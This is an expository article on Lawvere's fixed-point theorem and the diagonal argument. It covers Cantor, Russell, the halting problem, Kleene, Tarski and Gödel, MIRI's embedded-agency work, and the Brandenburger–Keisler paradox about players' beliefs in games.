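# Lawvere's fixed-point theorem in logic, game theory and the theory of embedded agents

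## Diagonal arguments, beliefs about beliefs, and agents inside their world

Lawvere's fixed-point theorem is a result in category theory, the branch of mathematics that studies structures and the maps between them. The American mathematician F. William Lawvere published it in 1969. The proof takes a few lines, and the theorem implies Cantor's theorem that some infinite sets are larger than others, Russell's paradox about sets, Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, and Turing's result that no program can decide, for every program, whether it halts. All of these use the diagonal argument, a method of proof that applies each item of a list to itself and alters the results to build something the list cannot contain. nLab's *diagonal argument*, an entry in a wiki on category theory, describes such arguments as limiting how far a set can "talk about" its own elements.

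In *From Lawvere to Brandenburger-Keisler*, Abramsky and Zvesper (2010) used Lawvere's theorem to rederive a paradox about what two players in a game can believe about each other. Starting in 2017, AI safety researchers used it to study agents that must reason about agents like themselves.

### Cantor's argument on a small table

Georg Cantor published his diagonal argument in 1891, though according to nLab, Paul du Bois-Reymond anticipated him in 1874. A table with three referees, a, b and c, as both its rows and its columns is enough to show how the argument works. An entry is 1 if the referee in the row vouches for the referee in the column, and 0 otherwise.

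| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **b** | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **c** | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The diagonal, read from the top left, is 1, 0, 0. Flipping each entry gives a new row, 0, 1, 1. This row differs from a's row in the first place, from b's in the second and from c's in the third, so it is not in the table. Its 1s mark b and c, the two referees who do not vouch for themselves, and none of the three referees vouches for exactly those two.

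Adding a fourth referee, d, who vouches for b and c but not for a, does not fill the gap. Since d is now one of the referees, the table needs a fourth column as well as a fourth row, and d must either vouch for d or not. If d does not, the referees who fail to vouch for themselves are b, c and d, and nobody vouches for exactly those three. If d does, the missing row is still the one that picks out only b and c, because d's own row now has an extra 1 at the end. Adding another referee to supply the missing row would again enlarge the table and leave a row missing.

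For a finite table, counting proves this more simply. Three places with two possible entries each allow 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 different rows, and the table has room for only three. The diagonal argument doesn't rely on counting, so it also works for infinite tables, where counting gives no answer. Cantor's own example has a row and a column for every real number from 0 to 1. He defined the missing row as the function whose value at each number x differs from the entry in row x and column x.

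The argument needs a table in which items apply to items, so that the same items label the rows and the columns, and a flip that changes every possible entry. The entries can be anything for which such a flip exists. The programmer Bartosz Milewski runs the argument on a list of decimal expansions, with a rule that sends the digit 8 to 3 and otherwise adds one modulo nine. Any other rule that changes every digit would work too. If only one entry is possible, no such flip exists and the argument fails, as it should, because there is then only one possible row and any table contains it.

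The computer scientist Noson Yanofsky points out in *A Universal Approach to Self-Referential Paradoxes, Incompleteness and Fixed Points* that the argument does not strictly need the diagonal, which is just the simplest way to make sure of changing an entry in every row. In the referees' table, one could instead flip c's opinion of a, a's opinion of b and b's opinion of c. This gives the row 0, 1, 0, which is also missing from the table, without using anyone's opinion of themselves. Yanofsky asks whether self-reference then plays any real role in these paradoxes, and leaves the question open. The question is relevant to games, where the beliefs are one player's beliefs about someone else.

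### Functions, surjections and categories

A function from a set A to a set V assigns one member of V to each member of A. Each row of the referees' table is a function from {a, b, c} to {0, 1}. V is called the value set, and here it contains the possible answers in a row. The set of all functions from A to V is written Vᴬ, and in this example it has eight members.

A function from one set to another is a surjection when it reaches every member of the second set. The table is a function from A to Vᴬ because it sends each referee to a row, and Cantor's theorem is that no such function is a surjection when V is {0, 1}. The table is often easier to treat as a function f of two arguments, where f(x, y) is the entry in row x and column y. An item x then represents a function p when x's row lists the values of p, that is, when f(x, y) = p(y) for every y.

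A fixed point of a function α from V to V is an input v for which α(v) = v. The flip has none, since α(0) = 1 and α(1) = 0. By Lawvere's theorem, if the table's rows include every function from A to V, then every function from V to itself has a fixed point.

Lawvere stated this for categories. A category consists of objects and arrows from one object to another. An arrow from A to B and an arrow from B to C compose to give an arrow from A to C. Each object also has an identity arrow, which changes nothing when composed with another arrow. In the standard example, the objects are sets and the arrows are functions. A category may also have products. For sets, the product A × B is the set of all pairs (x, y) with x in A and y in B. A table is then an arrow from A × A to V, and reading its diagonal means sending x to (x, x) and then applying that arrow. A function from a one-point set picks out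 a single member of its target, so mathematicians can describe the "points" of an object using arrows, without referring to what the object contains.

The extra generality is useful because a category can have fewer arrows than there are functions. Between plain sets, any V with two or more members has a flip. But if V is the interval [0, 1] and the only arrows are continuous functions (those without jumps), there is no flip. The natural candidate, which sends v to 1 − v, leaves ½ where it was. Every other candidate also leaves some point where it was, because a continuous function from [0, 1] to itself starts at or above the line α(v) = v and finishes at or below it, so it must meet the line. The usual objection to a complete table therefore fails here, but this does not prove that a complete table exists, and whether one does turned out to be a hard question.

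### Beliefs about beliefs

Game theory studies decisions whose outcome depends on what several people choose. Its best-known tool is the Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices in which nobody gains by changing only their own choice. Many games have more than one equilibrium, and theorists spent years devising refinements to pick out the sensible ones. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015), epistemic game theory took shape in the 1980s as a response to that work. Its practitioners start from what the players believe about each other's choices and beliefs, and work out which choices are rational given those beliefs.

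Such beliefs are hard to model because they have no natural end. Ann has beliefs about what Bob will do, what Bob expects her to do, what Bob thinks she expects, and so on. In 1967–68, the economist John Harsanyi found a compact way to represent them. Each player has a set of possible types, and a player's type determines which types and choices of the other players they consider possible. Following the chain from type to type recovers the whole hierarchy of beliefs.

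A small example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the device. Ann chooses up or down, and Bob chooses left or right. Each gets 1 if the outcome is (up, left) or (down, right), and 0 otherwise. Each player has two types, labelled here A1 and A2 for Ann and B1 and B2 for Bob.

| Type | What this type considers possible |
|---|---|
| A1 | Bob is B1 and goes left, or Bob is B2 and goes left |
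| A2 | Bob is B2 and goes left |
| B1 | Ann is A1 and goes up |
| B2 | Ann is A2 and goes down |

A type believes a proposition when the proposition holds in everything the type considers possible. So both of Ann's types believe that Bob will go left. A2 also believes that Bob believes she will go down, because she considers only B2 possible and B2 expects only down. A1 does not believe this, because she considers it possible that Bob is B1 and expects up. A player who expects down should go right, so A2 believes that Bob will make a mistake by going left. Models of this kind deliberately allow such beliefs so that theorists can see what changes when they rule them out. The field's central result rules them out by assuming that all players are rational, that all believe this, that all believe that all believe it, and so on. Under these assumptions, no player uses a strategy that would be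 removed by repeatedly eliminating strictly dominated strategies (a strategy is strictly dominated if some alternative does better whatever the others do).

The example also leaves out many possible beliefs. No type of Ann believes that Bob will go right, for instance. Bob has four combinations of type and choice, so there are 16 sets of combinations that Ann might consider possible, but she has only two types. Game theorists call such omissions substantive assumptions and would like to know how few a model needs. As with the fourth referee, adding types doesn't settle the problem, because if Ann has more types, Bob needs more types to hold beliefs about them, and Ann then has more of Bob's types to hold beliefs about.

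Abramsky and Zvesper simplify the set-up further by dropping the choices. They keep a set of states for each player, a relation recording which of Bob's states Ann considers possible in each of hers, and a similar relation for Bob. Each relation is a table of 0s and 1s. Unlike the referees' table, Ann's has her own states down the side and Bob's along the top, so no entry applies a state to itself. But with both tables, Ann can ask whether Bob might be in a state in which he considers her present state possible. In 2006 Adam Brandenburger and H. Jerome Keisler used beliefs that loop back to the believer in this way to build a two-person version of Russell's paradox.

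### Agents inside their world

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit that worked on the theory of safe AI, came to self-reference by studying agents that are part of the world they act on. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) starts with two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei is playing a video game, which he sees only through the screen and affects only through the controller. He is clever enough to hold the whole game in his head, and he never has to think about himself because he is not in the game. Emmy is inside the world she is trying to affect. She has no screen or controller, and her own decision is one of the facts about that world.

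Most formal theories of rational action describe an agent like Alexei, who acts on his world from outside it. The main example in *Embedded Agency* is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, which weighs every computable environment it might be in and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. AIXI itself is uncomputable, so it is more powerful than anything it reasons about, and no environment it considers contains another AIXI.

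Demski and Garrabrant use the term "embedded agent" for an agent that lacks clear input and output channels, is smaller than its environment, can reason about and improve itself, and is made of parts like those of the world around it. They warn that these traits are interconnected. For instance, an environment much bigger than the agent may contain copies of it, which makes it less obvious where the agent's actions begin and end.

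Even choosing becomes puzzling for an agent that knows itself well enough to predict its own choice. Suppose it can take five dollars or ten and is certain that it will take the five. A standard calculation of the value of taking the ten divides by the probability that the agent will take it. That probability is zero, so the value is undefined.

Size is the more familiar obstacle. A fully detailed model of the world would include the agent in full detail, so it would have to be as big as the agent. The slogan "An agent can't fit inside its own head" is a bit too strong, since Demski and Garrabrant themselves use examples in which a program has access to its own source code, through a well-known trick called quining. But even with its own code, an agent of limited size cannot count on working out everything the code will do.

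Even with unlimited memory, another problem would remain. A mapmaker cannot correctly draw the final route of an unfinished road if the builders look at each map and then take a different route. If only two routes are possible, the builders are applying Cantor's flip, and an accurate map would be its fixed point. Demski and Garrabrant find the same problem in rock-paper-scissors when each player is trying to win and can predict the other better than chance. Game theory addresses this by letting each player choose each move with probability 1/3.

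They object that that remedy gives the players knowledge of the world that an embedded agent would have to learn. They also object that game theorists divide the world into agents and everything else, and apply special rules to the agents.

### Two communities with one theorem

That complaint fits the Nash equilibrium better than it fits epistemic game theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describing the aims of the field, quotes the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's view that other people's acts are "just facts about an uncertain world", which is close to Emmy's view. But the standard models also assume that players are certain of their own strategies and beliefs, and that they believe every logical consequence of what they believe. Demski and Garrabrant treat these as idealisations that cannot be taken for granted in an embedded agent.

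Economists, logicians and computer scientists study players' beliefs, and the 2006 paradox was joint work by an economist, Brandenburger, and a mathematical logician, Keisler. Abramsky and Zvesper placed their paper at the intersection of epistemic game theory, logic and theoretical computer science. They took Lawvere's theorem partly from Yanofsky's exposition, which restates it using sets and functions for readers who don't know category theory.

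The MIRI researchers were a much smaller group, who called their subject agent foundations and published much of their work on online forums. In 2024 the institute shifted its focus to arguing publicly for a shutdown of frontier AI development, and it parted ways with its Agent Foundations team (MIRI 2024). Scott Garrabrant and others left at the end of June to continue as independent researchers, as MIRI announced in its newsletter. Demski was still without funding in August (Demski 2024, *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*).

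Economists and logicians worried about players who model each other, and safety researchers worried about agents who model a world with agents in it. People in both groups took up Lawvere's 1969 fixed-point theorem. Did it bring the two groups together?

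## Lawvere's theorem, its proof and what it covers

Both groups started from the same four-line proof. For plain sets, the proof shows that if every function from A to V is a row of a table f like the referees', then every function α from V to V has a fixed point.

### The proof

1. Choose any α from V to V, and define a function p from A to V by p(y) = α(f(y, y)). In other words, go down the diagonal and apply α to each entry.
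2. Every function from A to V is a row, so some item x represents p. That means f(x, y) = p(y) for every y in A.
3. Since x is itself an item of A, this holds for y = x, and so f(x, x) = p(x).
4. By the definition of p, p(x) = α(f(x, x)). Replacing f(x, x) with p(x) gives p(x) = α(p(x)).

So p(x) is a fixed point of α. The proof also locates it, at the cell where the row for p crosses the diagonal.

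Mathematicians use the theorem either to conclude from a complete table that fixed points exist, or to conclude from an α without fixed points, such as the flip, that no complete table exists. Lawvere (2006), in *Diagonal Arguments and Cartesian Closed Categories*, a reprint of his 1969 paper with a new commentary, remarks that the diagonal argument is this second use, the contrapositive of his theorem. Cantor's theorem is the case where V is {0, 1}.

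For a given α, the proof uses only one row of the table, the row for p, so the table doesn't have to be complete. Yanofsky pointed out that only functions built the way p is need rows, and Roberts (2021), in *Substructural fixed-point theorems and the diagonal argument*, cut the requirement to a single row. This makes the backward direction more specific, since it shows that if α has no fixed point, p itself is missing from the table.

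*A Survey on Lawvere's Fixed-Point Theorem* (Higuchi, 2026) shows that, for plain sets, a complete table exists only when A has at least one member and V has exactly one. If V has distinct members u and v, the function that sends u to v and everything else to u has no fixed point, so the table must be missing a row. The forward direction therefore gives only trivial fixed points for plain sets, and getting nontrivial ones requires allowing fewer functions.

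### A table that is complete

Higuchi works through an example in which the items of A and the answers in V are both sets of natural numbers. Higuchi reads a set of numbers as a set of instructions, each with its own code number. Each instruction has the form "if the input contains every number in F, output n", where F is a finite set that may be empty. In Higuchi's coding, 14 stands for "always output 4" and 98 stands for "output 7 if the input contains both 1 and 2".

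The entry f(a, b) is the set of numbers that the instructions in a produce from the input b. If a is {14, 98}, the input {1} gives {4} and the input {1, 2} gives {4, 7}.

The allowed functions, called Scott-continuous, are those whose output on any set is the union of their outputs on its finite subsets. Every allowed function is a row of this table. Its row contains an instruction for each finite set u and each number n that the function outputs on u. The table is therefore complete, and by Lawvere's theorem every allowed function has a fixed point. For example, the function that adds 1 to every number in its input and then includes 0 in the result has the set of all natural numbers as a fixed point.

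The function that replaces a set with its complement, the set of all numbers not in it, would be a flip, but it is not one of the allowed functions. Adding a number to the input would remove that number from the output, and no set of instructions of this kind can do that.

Something similar happens in the untyped lambda calculus, a minimal programming language in which any expression can take any other as input. It contains fixed-point combinators, which are expressions that return a fixed point of any function they are given. nLab's *Lawvere's fixed point theorem* lists these among the theorem's positive applications.

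### Points and arrows

A category specifies which functions are allowed. The version of the theorem for categories needs products and a terminal object, written 1, which has exactly one arrow to it from every object. In the category of sets, any one-point set is terminal. A point of an object A is an arrow from 1 to A.

An arrow f from A × A to V is weakly point-surjective if, for every arrow p from A to V, there is a point x of A such that f(x, y) = p(y) for every point y of A. Lawvere's theorem for categories is that if such an f exists, every arrow α from V to V has a fixed point, which is now a point of V. The proof is the same four lines, but we must also check that p is an arrow of the category. It is, because it is the composite of three arrows, the first copying y into the pair (y, y), the second f and the third α.

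The word "weakly" is there because different arrows can agree at every point. Higuchi's example is a set {*, a, b} with a symmetry that swaps a and b and fixes *. Arrows in this category must respect such symmetries. The terminal object has only one member, which its symmetry fixes, so an arrow from it can only land on *. The arrow that sends all three members to 0 therefore agrees at the only point, *, with the arrow that sends * to 0 and both a and b to 1. Weak point-surjectivity requires only that a row match p at points, which is enough for the proof because the proof compares them only at the point x.

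Lawvere stated the theorem mainly for cartesian closed categories, in which the functions from A to V form an object Vᴬ and the table becomes an arrow from A to Vᴬ. He noted that the theorem does not need this object. Membership and similar relations are already tables, whether or not a space of functions exists. But he thought nobody would be likely to call the condition a kind of surjectivity without first picturing the table as a family of functions. He derived the version with products from the cartesian closed version through an embedding theorem, then called that proof "somewhat ridiculous" because a direct proof is just as short.

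### Why coming close is not enough

In category theory, the usual stand-in for a surjection is an epimorphism. An arrow e from X to Y is an epimorphism if any two different arrows out of Y stay different when composed with e. Between sets, the epimorphisms are exactly the surjections. In general, however, the theorem does not hold for every epimorphism from A to Vᴬ, and nLab gives a counterexample that uses a circle.

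Let A be the natural numbers, let V be the circle, and let the arrows be continuous functions. A function from A to V is then an infinite sequence of points on the circle. A list of sequences, one for each natural number, can come arbitrarily close to every sequence. This means that for any sequence, any n and any tolerance, some listed sequence is within that tolerance of it at each of the first n places. One such list contains all the sequences that use only rational angles, in degrees, and stay at zero from some place onwards.

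This list is an epimorphism from A to Vᴬ, because two continuous functions that agree on every listed sequence must agree on every sequence. But a quarter turn of the circle is continuous and has no fixed point.

On this example, the proof breaks down at the second step. Turning each entry on the diagonal of the list by 90 degrees gives a sequence p. The theorem requires a row that equals p at every place. Some listed sequences follow p very closely for a long way, but none equals it, because the sequence in row x is a quarter turn away from p at place x.

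### Weaker assumptions

Yanofsky's restatement for readers without category theory also does without function spaces. He worried that leaving out the categories might skip an important step. According to Roberts, he lost nothing. Lawvere's theorem is stated only in terms of points, so one can treat arrows that agree at every point as the same arrow. This gives a category of sets with some extra structure, and Yanofsky's version applies to it as long as the functions preserve that structure.

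Because the altered entries need not lie on the diagonal, Yanofsky can also give the rows and columns different labels, so this version involves no self-application. The set S labels the rows, T labels the columns, and a surjection β from T to S assigns at least one column to every row. The altered entries form the function p(t) = α(f(β(t), t)). If some row s represented p, one could pick a column t with β(t) = s, and the entry f(s, t) would be a fixed point of α.

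That is awkward for anyone who thinks self-reference drives these results. The logician James Owings had already run into this problem in *Diagonalization and the Recursion Theorem* (1973), where he proved an abstract theorem that covers several fixed-point results. He reported that many people believe something akin to self-reference must be present before the theorem can apply. He shared the impression but was not sure how to make it precise.

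Roberts asked how much of the category's structure the proof uses. The proof copies an item, applies f and applies α. It never takes a pair apart, so it doesn't need the projections, which send (x, y) to x or to y and are part of the definition of a product. It also doesn't use the ways of regrouping triples.

His example is the category of countably infinite sets with finite-to-one functions, which send only finitely many inputs to any one output. The projections from A × A are not finite-to-one, since infinitely many pairs begin with the same x. Lawvere's hypotheses therefore fail, but the diagonal argument still works. If f is a finite-to-one function from A × A to the natural numbers, then the function on A that sends y to f(y, y) + 1 is also finite-to-one, and it differs from every row of f.

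The proof needs copying, as Higuchi stresses. Linear logic lets each premise be used only once and has no general rule for copying, so this proof does not work there. Abramsky and Zvesper took a different approach and replaced functions with relations.

### Russell's paradox and the halting problem

The table below gives the ingredients of four applications.

| Result | A | V | f(x, y) | α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
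| Russell's paradox | all sets | {0, 1} | 1 if y is a member of x, otherwise 0 | the flip |
| Halting problem | programs | {0, 1} | 1 if program x halts on input y, otherwise 0 | the flip |
| Recursion theorem | programs | the functions that programs compute | what the program that x outputs on input y computes | the effect of rewriting a program |
| Tarski's theorem | numbers | sentences, counted as the same if provably equivalent | formula number x applied to y | negation |

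Russell's paradox follows almost immediately, because naive set theory assumes a complete table. By its comprehension principle, for any condition on sets there is a set of exactly the sets that meet it. Here p(y) is 1 when y is not a member of itself. A set x that represented p would be a member of itself exactly when it was not. Set theorists responded by restricting the principle so that a condition only picks out members of an existing set. The sets that are not members of themselves then do not form a set, and p has no row.

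Applying the theorem to the halting problem takes more steps. Programs are finite texts, so we can number them, and any program can take any program's number as input, including its own. The table f, whose rows record which inputs each program halts on, exists as a function whether or not anyone can compute it. The flip has no fixed point, so p is not a row. Since p(y) is 1 exactly when program y runs forever on its own number, no program halts on exactly the numbers of the programs that run forever on their own numbers.

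Suppose some program computes f. Then a second program could take y, use the first to compute f(y, y), halt if the answer is 0 and loop forever if it is 1. The second program would halt on exactly the numbers y for which f(y, y) = 0, which is impossible, so no program computes f. The theorem does not supply the step from an answer of 0 or 1 to halting or looping. Yanofsky builds that step into α, which in his version sends 0 to 1 and is undefined at 1.

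### How a universal machine can exist

The universal Turing machine is a single program U that can run every other program, so U(x, y) is the output of program x on input y. Every computable function is therefore a row of U, and Lawvere's theorem then seems to imply that every computable operation on numbers has a fixed point. Adding 1 is computable and has no fixed point, so at first sight the universal machine seems impossible.

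Let p(y) = U(y, y) + 1. Some program x computes p, so step 4 of the proof gives U(x, x) = U(x, x) + 1. No number satisfies this equation. To compute U(x, x), program x must first compute U(x, x), so it runs forever and never adds the 1. The value set of U is the natural numbers together with "undefined", and adding 1 to "undefined" gives "undefined". The fixed point that the theorem promises is therefore "undefined".

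*A Framework for Universality in Physics, Computer Science, and Beyond* (2023) extends Lawvere's theorem to settings like this one, where functions may be undefined for some inputs. A complete table still gives every α a fixed point, but that fixed point may be undefined. If a universal program always returned an answer, every fixed point would be a number. Since adding 1 changes every number, no universal program always returns an answer.

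We can still define a function with no fixed point by sending "undefined" to 0 and every number to "undefined". To compute it, a program would need to recognise when another program never halts, which a halting test would make possible. The universal machine and a halting test therefore cannot both exist.

People have tried a similar escape from the liar paradox, which concerns the sentence "This sentence is false". They assign the sentence a third truth value, "meaningless". Yanofsky shows that this does not help, because English speakers can also form the sentence "This sentence is false or meaningless". The matching α sends "true" to "false" and sends both "false" and "meaningless" to "true", so it has no fixed point. An extra value helps only if every available α maps it to itself. Programs leave "undefined" unchanged because they can't detect it, but English speakers can say that a sentence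 is meaningless.

### Programs that know their own number

Kleene's recursion theorem, from 1938, is an instance of Lawvere's theorem used in the forward direction. Suppose h is a computable procedure that takes the number of any program and returns the number of another. By the recursion theorem, some program e computes the same function as program h(e). Higuchi points out that if h adds 1, for instance, two programs with consecutive numbers must compute the same function, even though no number is its own successor.

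In the table for this theorem, f(x, y) is the function computed by the program whose number x outputs on input y. If x gives no output on y, f(x, y) is the function that is undefined everywhere. Let s(y) be the number of a program that first runs program y on input y and then runs the program whose number y outputs. Program s(y) then computes the diagonal entry f(y, y), and program h(s(y)) computes p(y). Because h and s are computable, some program x outputs h(s(y)) on every input y, and this x represents p. The fixed point gives e = s(x).

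We must also show that a single computable function s produces all these combined programs. This follows from the s-m-n theorem, a standard result in computability theory, by which we can mechanically build an input into a program.

Owings wrote that the usual proofs of the recursion theorem are so short that they are nearly impossible to analyse. He explained the theorem as a diagonal argument that fails. Normally, altering the diagonal of a table gives a sequence that is not a row of the table. But here the diagonal is itself a row, and applying the alteration α to any row gives a row. The altered diagonal is therefore a row, so α must leave some entry on the diagonal unchanged.

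One useful h maps the number n to a program that ignores its input and outputs n. The recursion theorem, applied to this h, gives a program that outputs its own number, which is the idea behind quining.

The derivation as I gave it in the table has a gap, because it requires α to be a function on V. Two programs may compute the same function while their rewritten versions compute different ones, and then α has no single value to return. Owings avoided this problem by letting α be a relation, which can link one function to several others. Bauer (2017), in *On fixed-point theorems in synthetic computability*, proved a form of Lawvere's theorem for multivalued maps, and it covers the recursion theorem.

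### Tarski's theorem and Gödel's theorem

Alfred Tarski proved that a consistent theory of arithmetic cannot define truth for its own sentences. To define it, the theory would need a formula True(z) such that, for every sentence S, the theory proves that S holds if and only if True holds of the code number of S.

Lawvere derived this by turning the theory into a category. Its arrows are terms and formulas, and two formulas count as the same arrow if the theory proves them equivalent. The points of V are the sentences. Negation is an arrow from V to V, and it has a fixed point only if the theory proves some sentence equivalent to its own negation, which would make the theory inconsistent.

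A weakly point-surjective table in this category would be a formula Sat(x, y) that is provably equivalent, for all x and y, to formula number x applied to y. So no consistent theory has such a formula. If a theory could define both a truth predicate True and the operation sub(x, y), which gives the code number of the sentence that results from putting y into formula number x, then True(sub(x, y)) would be such a formula. Arithmetic can define sub, so it can't define True.

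Gödel's first incompleteness theorem follows from Tarski's theorem because the theory can express provability but not truth. There is a formula Pr(z) such that the theory proves Pr of the code of S exactly when it proves S. Suppose the theory is consistent and also complete, so that for every sentence it proves either the sentence or its negation. If it proves S, then it proves Pr of the code of S. If it proves the negation of S, then by consistency it does not prove S, so it does not prove Pr of the code of S, and by completeness it proves the negation of Pr of the code of S. In both cases the theory proves that Pr of the code of S is equivalent to S, so Pr defines truth. Tarski's theorem rules this out, so if the theory is consistent, it is not complete.

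This argument assumes most of what Gödel had to prove. He had to number the formulas and the proofs, show that substitution and proof-checking are mechanical operations on those numbers, and show that arithmetic can express such operations. The words "exactly when" also require more than consistency, because a consistent theory might wrongly prove that a proof of S exists. Higuchi therefore assumes that the theory proves no false statement of this simple kind. J. Barkley Rosser showed that consistency is enough if one uses a more complicated formula. Gödel's second theorem, that such a theory cannot prove its own consistency, needs further arguments. Lawvere acknowledged in an appendix that it may require a specific relation between formulas and their numbers.

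Yanofsky instead uses the diagonal lemma. For every formula E(z), there is a sentence C that the theory proves equivalent to E applied to C's code number. If E(z) expresses "no proof of sentence number z exists", C is Gödel's sentence, which the theory proves equivalent to the statement that C has no proof. In Yanofsky's derivation, α sends each sentence to E applied to that sentence's code number, and C is a fixed point of α.

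The gap from the recursion theorem appears here too. Equivalent sentences have different code numbers, and E might be a formula such as "z = 17", which is true of one number and false of the other. So α is not well defined if equivalent sentences count as the same. Higuchi avoids this by working with code numbers throughout and using provable equivalence only to compare the finished sentences.

### What the unification explains

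Lawvere may only have named a step that all these proofs already shared. The difficult parts are substitution, coding and the s-m-n theorem, and his theorem provides none of them. Some authors who use it treat it as optional. *Comparing and Contrasting Arrow's Impossibility Theorem and Gödel's Incompleteness Theorem* (2025) presents three diagonal proofs directly and adds that they can easily be rewritten as applications of Lawvere's theorem. *Hilbert's tenth problem, Gödel's incompleteness, Halting problem, a unifying perspective* (2018) sets out to "demystify" the theorem by dropping the categories and using plain sets and maps.

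Lawvere might not have minded that the proof looks easy. In his 2006 commentary, he wrote that he had aimed to demystify Gödel's and Tarski's theorems by showing that they follow from "some very simple algebra". He disliked the grand conclusions that people drew from Gödel's theorem.

The better defence of the theorem is that it separates the assumptions. The contradiction requires a table that exists in the setting, a way to copy items, a row for p and an α without fixed points. At least one of these must fail, and which one varies by case. Set theorists gave up the row for p. In Tarski's theorem no formula can define the table, and in the halting problem no program can compute it. The universal machine has the table and every row, but no α without fixed points. It is not obvious from reading the original proofs separately that these are different ways to avoid the same contradiction.

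Yanofsky goes further and writes that "there really are no paradoxes. There are limitations." He had trouble with two of his own examples. One is Richard's paradox, where the rows are the decimal expansions of the numbers between 0 and 1 that English sentences describe, and α replaces each digit i with 9 − i. The altered diagonal should be a number that no English sentence describes, but the instructions for constructing it seem to describe it.

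Yanofsky passes on a suggestion from Jay Kangel that the problem lies in the table. To tell whether the sentence "Let x be a red cow if Goldbach's conjecture is true, and 3/4 if it is false" describes a number, one must first settle the conjecture, so the list of sentences that describe numbers is not well defined in the way the argument requires.

His second example is Löb's paradox, which appears to prove every sentence A. It applies the diagonal lemma to the formula "if sentence number z is true, then A". Yanofsky first thought of restricting the formulas to which the lemma applies. A reviewer suggested instead that the theory cannot define the operation that turns a number back into the sentence it encodes. The reviewer's explanation seems better, since a formula that did this for every sentence would be a truth predicate, which Tarski's theorem rules out.

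In both cases the theorem was useful as a checklist, but someone still had to examine the table to find what was wrong with it. For Cantor's theorem alone, the checklist adds very little to the original proof. It is more useful when people agree that an argument ends in contradiction but disagree about which premise to drop.

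## The Brandenburger–Keisler paradox

Brandenburger and Keisler found a contradiction of this kind in the way game theorists talk about beliefs. Brandenburger and Keisler (2006), in *An Impossibility Theorem on Beliefs in Games*, asked whether talk of what Ann believes Bob believes about her involves self-reference, and whether an impossibility result follows from it. One does, and it comes from this sentence:

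> Ann believes that Bob assumes that Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong.

### The paradox in words

An assumption here is a person's strongest belief, which implies everything else they believe. Suppose Bob's strongest belief is that Ann is in Paris. He then also believes that she is in France and in Europe. If she is really in Lyon, only the first of these beliefs is wrong, so it is unclear whether "Bob's belief" is wrong. His assumption is wrong, because it is the belief that she is in Paris.

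Now suppose that the sentence is true, and ask whether Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong.

Suppose the answer is yes, so Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong. She thinks Bob assumes that she believes this. Since she does believe it, she thinks his assumption is right. Then she does not believe that it is wrong, which contradicts the answer yes.

Suppose the answer is no, so Ann does not believe that Bob's assumption is wrong. She still believes that Bob assumes that she does. In her view, then, he has assumed something false. This means she does believe that his assumption is wrong, which contradicts the answer no.

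In both cases Ann compares what Bob assumes about her with what she believes, so the argument needs her to be right about her own beliefs. It also uses the word "wrong", which makes it a two-person relative of the liar paradox. Brandenburger and Keisler's formal version uses neither the word "wrong" nor any beliefs that Ann has about herself, and is instead the relative of Russell's paradox.

### Belief models

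A belief model needs only a nonempty set of states for each player and two relations, Ra and Rb. Ra(x, y) holds when Ann, in state x, considers Bob's state y possible, and Rb(y, x) holds when Bob, in state y, considers Ann's state x possible. Ra(x) is the set of Bob's states that Ann considers possible in x, and Rb(y) is the set of Ann's states that Bob considers possible in y.

Brandenburger and Keisler require that, in every state, a player considers at least one state of the other player possible. They also require that each player has at least one state in which that player rules out some state of the other. A model may also contain other relations, such as ones for the players' beliefs about themselves, but the proof does not use them.

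A predicate is a set of one player's states. As before, Ann in state x believes a predicate P if every state in Ra(x) is in P. She assumes P if Ra(x) equals P. So in each state she assumes exactly one predicate, and she believes that predicate and every predicate that contains it.

Bob's assumption in state y is therefore the set Rb(y), and it is wrong about Ann if her actual state is not in that set. The diagonal predicate D formalizes "Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong". A state x of Ann's is in D when no state y of Bob's satisfies both Ra(x, y) and Rb(y, x), which means that Ann in state x is sure that Bob has ruled out the state she is in.

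The paradoxical sentence becomes "in state x, Ann believes that Bob assumes D", and no state x in any belief model satisfies it.

1. If x is in D, take any state y that Ann considers possible in x. Since x is in D, Bob in y rules out x. But in y he assumes D, so he considers every state in D possible, including x.
2. If x is not in D, then Ann considers possible some state y in which Bob considers x possible. In y he assumes D, so he considers only states in D possible. That puts x in D after all.

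### A model with two states for each player

Let Ann's states be 1 and 2, and Bob's u and v.

| State | What the player considers possible |
|---|---|
| Ann's 1 | u |
| Ann's 2 | u |
| Bob's u | 1 |
| Bob's v | 2 |

In both of her states, 1 and 2, Ann considers only u possible. In u, Bob considers 1 possible and rules out 2, so 1 is not in D and 2 is. D is therefore {2}. Bob assumes D in state v, where 2 is the only state he considers possible. But Ann never believes that Bob assumes D, because in u he assumes {1}.

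Suppose we try to supply the missing belief by adding a state 3 in which Ann considers only v possible. Bob rules out 3 in v, so 3 belongs to D, and D becomes {2, 3}. But Bob still assumes {2} in v, so he no longer assumes D there. We could then change v so that he considers both 2 and 3 possible. But then Bob no longer rules out 3 in v, the only state Ann considers possible in state 3, so 3 drops out of D. D is {2} again, while Bob now assumes {2, 3} in v. As with the fourth referee, each repair changes the predicate it was meant to match.

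### The impossibility theorem

The two-state model also has more ordinary gaps. For instance, Ann never considers v possible, so she never assumes {v}. Finite models always have gaps because they have more predicates than states. Brandenburger had already used Cantor's theorem in 2003 to show that every belief model, finite or infinite, has some nonempty predicate that is never assumed.

The 2006 theorem covers only predicates that the players could put into words, meaning those expressible in the model's first-order language. Formulas in this language are built from the model's relations using "and", "or", "not", "for every" and "there is". If the model has finitely or countably many relations, there are only countably many such formulas. An infinite model then has enough states for all of them, so a counting argument can no longer rule out completeness.

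A belief model is assumption-complete for a language if, whenever a formula of the language defines a nonempty predicate on one player's states, the other player has a state in which they assume that predicate. Brandenburger and Keisler proved that no belief model is assumption-complete for its own first-order language. Adding relations to the model does not avoid this result, because the model's language then includes those relations too.

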